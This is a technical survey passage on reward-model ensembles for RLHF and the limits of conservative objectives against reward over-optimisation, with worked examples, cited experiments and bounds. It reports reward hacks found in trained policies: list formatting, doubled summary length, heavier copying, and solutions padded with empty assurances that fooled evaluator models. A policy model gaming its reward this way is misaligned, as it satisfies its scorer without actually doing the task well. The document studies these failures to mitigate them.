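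Developers cannot easily avoid over-optimisation by picking the best single reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons was not over-optimised in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses were.

### Making the members differ

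A random seed sets the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training comparisons. Coste and colleagues varied only these two things between ensemble members. They trained every member on all the data, because a reward model trained on less data performs worse.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also resampled the data. For each ensemble member, they randomly gave each comparison either double weight or none, with equal probability, so every member learned from a different half of the data.

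Gleave and Irving then checked whether ensemble members disagree more where the ensemble is wrong. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and used it to label a smaller training set for the ensembles. Members did disagree more where the ensemble was further from the truth, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.36. More members and larger models raised it modestly, and resampling made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

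### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k members give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning these into one reward:

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: R = the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose three members each give response A a score of 3, but give response B scores of 6, 5 and 1. B's scores lie 2, 1 and 3 points from their mean of 4, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.67.

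| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 | B |
| Worst case | 3 | 1 | A |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 1.67 | A |

The mean reduces the effect of one member's mistake, but a large enough mistake still changes the result. The worst-case rule stops the policy from exploiting an overrated response as long as one member does not overrate it, but one overly harsh member is enough to give a good response a low score. If B is the better answer, both cautious rules get this example wrong. The weighted rule lies between the mean and the worst case, and here it would pick B for any λ below about 0.21. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula.

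The cautious rules also depend on the constant added to all of a member's scores for a prompt, which the comparisons don't determine. Suppose the third member's scores for both responses were 4 points higher. A would then have 3, 3 and 7, and B would have 6, 5 and 5. The mean would still favour B by one point, but the other two rules would now favour B as well, by 5 to 3 and by 5.22 to 2.56. If a change of language shifted the members' scores by different amounts, it could alter the cautious rewards in the same way without changing any member's ranking.

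The scale of the scores also matters, because variance is in squared units. Multiplying every score in the original example by 0.4 changes the weighted rule's choice to B, by a score of 1.23 to 1.20. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, avoids this dependence on scale but not the first problem.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues reproduced Gao and colleagues' proxy-and-gold design with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label the better of two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, then trained the proxies on those labels.

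In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Each ensemble combined five reward models, and the baseline was the average result from optimising against each one separately.

The best-of-n sampling experiments went up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats from the starting policy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and weighted rules showed no over-optimisation. The mean over-optimised with noisy labels, but its final score was still well above the baseline.

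Percentage gains in a reward score are hard to interpret because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The researchers also counted how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer to a single reward model's answer. With noisy labels and the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles using the three rules won between 57.8% and 58.3% of these comparisons, a much smaller advantage than readers might infer from the 75% figure. The next table gives the percentage win rates for the smallest and largest proxies with noisy labels.

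| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7 | 72.3 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 61.3 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 63.1 |

The choice of rule mattered more under reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies, the mean was hardly better than a single reward model, while the weighted rule won 59% of the time. The large proxies were about the size of the policy, so the benefit did not depend on the reward model being much smaller.

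In PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and weighted rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the mean rule did best with a weight of 0.1. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

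Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean reward, but only by about 20% under the weighted rule, even with λ at 0.1. Penalising variance therefore kept the policy to responses the members agreed on, but it could not rule out responses that all of them overrated.

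Adding ensemble members improved results noticeably up to four members, but little beyond that. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, and the advantage persisted with more training data and with 35% of the labels flipped.

Coste and colleagues' clearest results call for some caution because they come from data with random label errors. Without those errors, over-optimisation was hard to observe in best-of-n sampling. Differently seeded ensemble members can fit random errors in different ways. But human labellers also make patterned errors, such as favouring longer answers, and every member can learn those.

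In sample answers, the weighted rule prevented repetition but not factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the weighted rule wrote varied, readable prose, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually about 14 miles south.

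### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the members' weights. If φ₁ to φ_k are the lists of weights in k trained reward models, the combined model has the weights

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_k) / k.

The result is one reward model that costs no more to run than a single member.

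Averaging the members' weights works here because they share a pretrained backbone and fine-tuning moves them only a short distance. It usually fails for networks trained from scratch, which can store the same feature in different places. Ramé and colleagues found that a model made by blending two members' weights was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies. To keep the members compatible, they trained the head on a frozen backbone before fine-tuning the whole network, which limits how much a randomly initialised head can distort the hidden states. They made the members differ by varying the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and starting checkpoint.

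*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) identifies constant gradients during training as one condition under which weight averaging works. The score is then a linear function of the weights, so averaging weights gives exactly the same result as averaging scores. Any advantage of weight averaging over score averaging must come from the score being nonlinear in the weights.

A simplified version of Ramé and colleagues' argument shows how that can happen. Suppose a feature of the text affects the score through the product of two weights, one in the backbone that detects the feature and one in the head that rewards it. Each training run sets both weights to 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves both at 0. Over many runs, averaging the scores gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights instead makes each weight p, so the feature's strength is p².

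A feature that 90% of runs learn drops in strength from 0.90 to 0.81, while one that 20% of runs learn drops from 0.20 to 0.04. Weight averaging therefore suppresses the quirks of individual runs more strongly, and in this model deeper networks would suppress them further. A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full strength, whether it is a real sign of quality or a bias towards length.

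To test the idea, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels and compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores. The weight averages reproduced fewer of the flipped labels, so they had memorised less of the noise. They were slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples and more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies. The p² argument predicts this pattern, although the gain on those summaries was less than about one percentage point.

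The differences were larger under optimisation. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the reward models were built on a small version of Google's PaLM. A large PaLM model labelled the training comparisons and later judged the policies. A separate reward model, larger than the proxies, gave the gold score.

Ramé and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. The gold score still declined eventually, but averaging more models delayed the decline and allowed a weaker KL penalty. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but did not raise the peak score, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

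The 79.4% does not measure the advantage over an ordinary ensemble. For that ensemble, the researchers averaged the scores of only two models to save computation. A weight average of two models also gave higher gold scores than this ensemble, which is good evidence for weight averaging, but they did not compare the two methods with six models each. The judge was the model whose preferences the reward models had learned, so the win rates measure how well a policy satisfied that model, and people might judge differently.

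Weight averaging produces one score instead of one per member, so there is no disagreement to penalise and no minimum to take. It also requires members with the same architecture and pretraining, whereas an ordinary ensemble can combine unrelated models.

How much averaging loses by discarding the separate scores depends on how hard the policy optimises. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, found that the mean did about as well as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Their best-of-n tests stopped at n = 200, about 4.3 nats from the starting policy. Coste and colleagues saw over-optimisation with the mean in tests that went almost twice as far.

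### Sharing one backbone

Sharing one backbone among several heads also saves memory. If the backbone has P parameters and each head has H, a full ensemble of k members needs k(P + H) parameters, while k heads on a shared backbone need P + kH. In a 7-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, each additional linear head adds only about 4,000 parameters.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three heads on a shared backbone with three separate reward models. The proxies and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both ensembles used the worst-case rule.

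With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during PPO. The shared backbone prevented much of the decline and reached a gold score similar to that of the full ensemble. It also took much less compute to train. The full ensemble still over-optimised when its members were trained for only one pass over the data, so each member needed three. The shared model needed a single pass, compared with nine in total for the full ensemble.

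The full ensemble in this comparison may have been weaker than it could have been. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth. The gold model and the proxies also all came from the OPT family, and the experiments covered one dataset.

Sharing a backbone also limits what the heads can disagree about. With linear heads, member i gives the score wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is its list of weights and h is the hidden state. The mean of these scores is

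(w₁ · h + … + w_k · h) / k = w̄ · h, where w̄ is the average of the heads.

Averaging the scores of several linear heads on a shared backbone gives the same score as one linear head. Training several heads may still change the backbone, but under the mean rule the finished ensemble is equivalent to an ordinary reward model. The minimum and the variance contain more information, so Ahmed and colleagues' choice of the worst-case rule is sensible. But if the backbone gives a good and a bad response the same hidden state, each head must give them the same score. Ensemble members with separate backbones might still distinguish them.

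Adapters restore some of that variety. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Each member has its own corrections, so the members' hidden states can differ. If each adapter has L parameters, the ensemble has P + k(H + L) in total.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the designs using three members and a 7-billion-parameter Llama backbone. Adapters performed poorly when the backbone had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole shared backbone, with a separate head for each member, on part of the data. With GPT-4 as judge, the adapters and the full ensemble did best in best-of-n sampling. In PPO, the full ensemble needed too much memory to run, so only the other two designs could be compared. Policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35 points on MT-Bench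 and those trained with separate heads averaged 4.20, with a margin of about 0.1 on each, so the difference could be chance.

Adapters can still end up too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that disagreement between five ordinary adapters rose quickly early in optimisation, but after that did little to separate good responses from over-optimised ones.

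Their remedy adds a diversity term to training. The term is computed by stacking one matrix from each adapter, and it favours a high ratio of the sum of the stack's singular values to the stack's overall size. The singular values measure the stack's extent in different directions. If two adapters each consist of one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles.

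With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Using a Llama 2 backbone, accuracy on human comparisons was 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model. The term made no difference to accuracy with a much smaller backbone.

A policy trained on the mean score of the diverse adapters still over-optimised. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the adapters disagree, stopped this in the summarisation experiments. It lowered the proxy score and raised the gold score. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unfamiliar responses.

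### What an ensemble costs

These designs differ most in the computing resources they need during reinforcement learning, when the reward model has to score every new response. The table assumes five members and a 7-billion-parameter backbone, with adapters of the size that Zhai and colleagues used.

| Design | Parameters in memory | Passes through a backbone per response | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
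| Full ensemble | 35 billion | 5 | Yes |
| Averaged weights | 7 billion | 1 | No |
| Shared backbone, separate heads | 7 billion | 1 | Yes, from the same hidden state |
| Shared backbone, adapters | 7.1 billion | 5 | Yes |

At two bytes per parameter, the full ensemble takes about 70 gigabytes, not counting the policy and the other networks that PPO keeps in memory. Adapters save most of that memory but not the computation, because each one changes the hidden states and needs its own pass. Averaging the weights leaves only one model to run, but developers still have to train all five members.

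Coste and colleagues argued that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger reward model, since it only requires fine-tuning copies of an existing backbone, while a larger model first needs compute-intensive pretraining. That argument is weaker when a larger pretrained backbone is already available, because a developer could use the same memory for one 35-billion-parameter reward model. These experiments do not compare that option with an ensemble. Regularisation also takes less compute than an ensemble, and Yang and colleagues' single regularised model was usually more accurate than a three-member ensemble.

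The standard objection to ensembles is still that they often require extra training or inference, which *UMM-RM* (2025) cites in proposing a merged reward model. Researchers still use disagreement as a signal of uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the disagreement within an ensemble with that among three simulated annotators. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains a reward model to estimate a calibrated range for each score. These are all research proposals, and they don't show how often developers use ensembles to train the models they release.

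## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Combining scores helps when one member of an ensemble overrates a response and the others do not. If every member overrates it by the same amount, the average is as wrong as any single score, the lowest score is also too high, and there is no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble's protection therefore depends on how much its members' errors overlap.

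### How much error an average keeps

Suppose each of k members scores responses with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, averaging five members with ρ = 0.8 leaves an error variance of 0.84σ², a reduction of only 16%. With ρ = 0.2, it leaves 0.36σ². Averaging fifty members instead lowers these figures to 0.80σ² and 0.22σ², but no number of members can bring the variance below ρσ².

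Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out where the rest goes. Once the scores are on a common scale with no offsets between members, their expected variance around the mean is

σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1) / k.

With five members, the disagreement is 0.16σ² at ρ = 0.8 and 0.64σ² at ρ = 0.2. In each case the disagreement and the error left after averaging add up to σ², so averaging removes only the error that shows up as disagreement. The ensemble with ρ = 0.8 has a quarter as much disagreement as the other but more than twice as much remaining error, so a developer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would choose the less accurate ensemble.

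*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by language models from three companies on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations between reward models' errors are harder to measure because the true quality of a response is rarely known.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

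Gleave and Irving had suspected that ensemble members are too alike when they all start from one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Between runs of the same size, they changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build an ensemble from five members with different pretraining seeds, or from five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

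The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the news task, they learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model evidently make some of the same mistakes. The reward models tested performed about equally well on familiar data but differed more under best-of-n sampling. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 over a single draw. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models that shared its pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by those with a different pretraining seed.

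A larger T5 reward model supplied the gold score. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, the larger model scored that summary above the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with five pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, with n = 32, the corresponding rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

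Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The next table shows the gold score for Reddit summaries as the KL penalty weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
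| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

Nothing prevented the fall at the smallest size. At the middle size, only the ensemble with different pretraining seeds kept improving. At the largest size, the two ensembles performed equally well by the end, although the pretraining ensemble still did better when the researchers took the median of the members' scores or penalised disagreement between members.

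These figures also allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a larger model. A single 770-million-parameter reward model did far better than an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, even though the ensemble has more parameters in total. At the next size up, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds matched a single 3-billion-parameter model in best-of-64 sampling (85.0% against 85.3%) and beat it in reinforcement learning. But that ensemble needed five pretraining runs, which few developers would pay for.

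Eisenstein and colleagues also added a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² to deal with the arbitrary constant in each member's scores. This is the pairwise centring term that had lowered accuracy in *BaseReward*. Even with this penalty, averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as the cautious rules or better.

Their conclusions were more pessimistic than those of Coste and colleagues, whose training labels came from a gold model. They used human comparisons instead and still found over-optimisation. Their own gold model probably understated the problem because it had been trained on the same comparisons. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them, revealed more cases where further optimisation made the responses worse.

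### The reward hacks that survived

The researchers found five faults in the policies' outputs that ensembles did not prevent, even when the members had different pretraining seeds. Assistant policies came to write about half of their answers as lists when the ensemble supplied the reward, and the same happened with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the post also became about twice as long. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that states less is less likely to contain an error.

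The copying started as a slight preference in the human data, which optimisation exaggerated. The lists are harder to explain, because only about 8% of the answers in the training data were in list form, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad examples, but may all extrapolate in the same way far from the data. Optimisation can then move the policy into a region where all the members agree on a wrong score.

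A new pretraining seed is also a modest change, since the architecture, web corpus and preference data stay the same. Different backbones produce clearer differences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma backbones using the same comparisons and settings. The models then scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make it small.

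An ensemble built only on Gemma would share Gemma's leaning, so disagreement among its members would not reveal it. Regularisation may preserve such biases. GRM models built on the two backbones still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues note that GRM's text-generation loss, which preserves the backbone's features, could be the reason, but they did not test this.

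### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members of an ensemble score lists one point higher than equally informative prose. Either lists really are one point better, or every member overrates them by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two.

Afrin and Shihab prove in general that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error all its members share. They write each member's score as the sum of the response's true quality, that member's offset for the prompt, and an error that varies between responses. Any quantity that averages zero over responses can be added to the true quality and subtracted from every member's error without changing any score. Detecting a shared error therefore takes outside evidence, such as a checkable answer, or extra assumptions about the errors.

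When a stronger reward model is used as the standard for measuring shared errors, its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. If those mistakes are independent noise with variance τ², they add τ² to the measured variance of the average error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, measuring against one standard with τ² = 1 gave 1.626. Combining two standards with independent noise gave 0.623. Real reward models are unlikely to be independent, and they may not even roughly agree. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried as standards had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A gold model's mistakes affect every experiment that relies on it in the same way.

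### A limit on what a search can exploit

For best-of-n sampling, Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error, or more strictly a number that limits both its spread and its tails. On average, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

average offset + √(2v log n),

and its quality falls short of the best available response's by at most 2√(2v log n). The offset drops out of the second limit because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

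The first limit holds because the winner's error cannot be larger than the largest of the n errors. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponential over all n errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the average largest error to (log n)/t + tv/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2 log n / v).

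With σ² = 1, n = 100 and no offset, the limit on overstatement is 3.03 for a single reward model. An ensemble of five lowers it to 2.78 if ρ = 0.8 and to 1.82 if ρ = 0.2.

The condition on the tails is the weak point, and measuring covariances cannot establish it. A rare kind of response that every member greatly overrates might barely change the variance, but a large search would find it. The result also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution on which the errors average zero. An extension lets each new candidate depend on earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and have light tails given that history. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy to responses where the calibration fails, so the guarantee does not cover unrestricted policy training.

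In simulations built to meet the assumptions, the limit on the average loss of quality was very loose. Across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the limit.

The experiments with real reward models are small. Averaging four members from three model families reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent members would. Error was measured against another reward model, whose own noise would make the ensemble look less diverse than it was.

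A later experiment avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each question from a weak 360-million-parameter model, and tested all 31 possible ensembles. The full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Under the mean rule, it picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test questions (10.0%), although about 37% of the questions had a correct answer among the 32. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement raised this to 13 questions (10.8%).

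They also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit from these data, using a version of the theorem for bounded scores. With only 80 pairs of answers, the variance was too uncertain to give a useful limit in any of the 855 cases they examined. They would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Do more members always help?

The argument for ever-larger ensembles is that each member carries some information about quality and different members make different mistakes, so the mistakes cancel in the average and a larger ensemble is a safer target for optimisation. Much of the evidence on this argument comes from panels of language models that vote, which is related to averaging reward scores but not the same.

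A new member that carries some information can still make an ensemble worse. Suppose a reward model has error variance 1, and a second model's errors are typically 50% larger, so its variance is 2.25. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, the average of the two has variance 0.96, slightly better than the first model alone. If ρ = 0.8, the average has variance 1.41, which is worse than the first model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

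Ensemble members also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are worth fewer independent votes than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On comparisons from RewardBench, which are closer to a reward model's task, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were worth only about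 two votes by this measure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so picking stronger members does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of small panels by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker but less redundant ones.

A panel of judges can outperform each of its members even when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations did so, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family usually helps more than adding another from a family already on the panel.

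Whether mistakes cancel depends on more than the average correlation between them. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of questions. Exactly two might be wrong on three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so that all three never fail together. Or all three might fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

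A smaller average error does not necessarily make a reward safer to optimise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics without giving it the answers. The reward was the log-probability an evaluator model assigned to "yes" when prompted to judge whether a solution was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had learned to pad its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

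One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, and all were prompted language models, so an ensemble of trained reward models might delay the collapse longer. Outside evidence did help in the single-evaluator setting, where showing the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of training problems largely prevented the collapse.

The argument therefore supports only the claim that adding a member reduces the average error when the new member is as good as the others and no more correlated with them than they are with each other. The reduction soon becomes tiny as more members are added, and the policy can still exploit errors that all the members share.

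### A prediction for languages

Afrin and Shihab say their work does not establish results for tasks outside English, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Reward models built on one multilingual backbone start with the same representations of each language. If the backbone represents Yoruba poorly, it may give a correct Yoruba answer and a fluent but wrong one nearly the same hidden state. Members fine-tuned from it on the same English comparisons would then tend to confuse the same answers. Their errors could be strongly correlated in Yoruba even if they were fairly independent in English, so their agreement on a Yoruba answer would be little evidence that the score was right. Adding seeds, heads or adapters would probably not help much, because the weakness comes from the backbone.

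The findings on pretraining seeds and inherited values support the premise that a backbone's errors remain after fine-tuning, although neither study compared languages. The prediction is about errors that differ between responses, not a constant added to the score of every Yoruba answer.

Disagreement between ensemble members may be a better warning of errors when the members have different backbones. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares how language models judge the same candidate answers in English and in other languages. When judgements in low-resource languages differed from those in English, a model called Jev had mainly accepted wrong answers that it rejected in English, while Qwen had mainly rejected right answers that it accepted in English. Two such judges in an ensemble should disagree more often in languages where both are weak, which would at least warn a developer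 that their judgements may be unreliable. But backbones that learned a language from the same scarce text could also share errors, so a developer could only tell whether to trust their agreement by testing them on answers in that language already known to be right or wrong.

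## Conservative objectives

Disagreement within an ensemble can show a developer that a score may be wrong, but training will continue to optimise the policy for that score unless the objective changes. Conservative objectives assume that the true reward is lower than the estimate where evidence is limited, a principle researchers call pessimism.

A developer can apply pessimism to the scores, by training the policy on a deliberately low estimate of the reward, or to the policy, by keeping its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Either way, the policy loses some good responses along with the bad ones that score well, so the approach helps only if the penalty falls mainly on overrated responses rather than on all unfamiliar ones.

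### The KL penalty and extreme errors

The default conservative objective is the KL penalty, which uses no information about where the reward model is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

They write the proxy reward as the true quality of a response plus an error, and their result concerns heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. A distribution in which that probability falls as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

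Suppose the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the starting policy. Pick a high threshold t, and imagine a new policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) · log(1 / P₀(reward > t)),

where P₀ is the probability under the starting policy. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in reward does not. The table gives exact divergences for c = 10, where the average reward rises by about 10 points or more in every case.

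| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL in nats, tail 1/t³ | KL in nats, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Since c can be any number, a policy can combine an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence cannot be much better than the starting policy. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses get no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

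The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. With a fixed penalty weight, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They worry more about training runs that hold the divergence at a set target, because the policy can then raise its reward by making a rare exploit more extreme instead of improving its responses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When the 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. A search for token sequences that Starling would overrate also found no way to gain much reward at low divergence. If 1% of a policy's responses used the best sequence found, the policy would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of more than 13 nats. The search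 covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out worse ones.

Light tails alone do not make the KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, both quality and error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence is the doubtful premise, and they give an example of what happens without it. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right except on middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors follow a wider bell curve centred on zero. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost every response with an extremely high reward is a middling one with a lucky error, so demanding ever higher rewards never produces excellent responses. (The paper gives the limiting quality as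 0. It is actually 1, because responses at the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models look light-tailed. If so, the KL penalty usually fails less because of rare, enormous errors than because of ordinary errors concentrated on mediocre responses.

### Making large changes cost more

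If rare, enormous errors did occur, a different measure of distance could contain them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. Writing w for a response's new probability divided by its old one, the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D = (1 / (α − 1)) · log(average of w^(α−1) over the new policy's responses).

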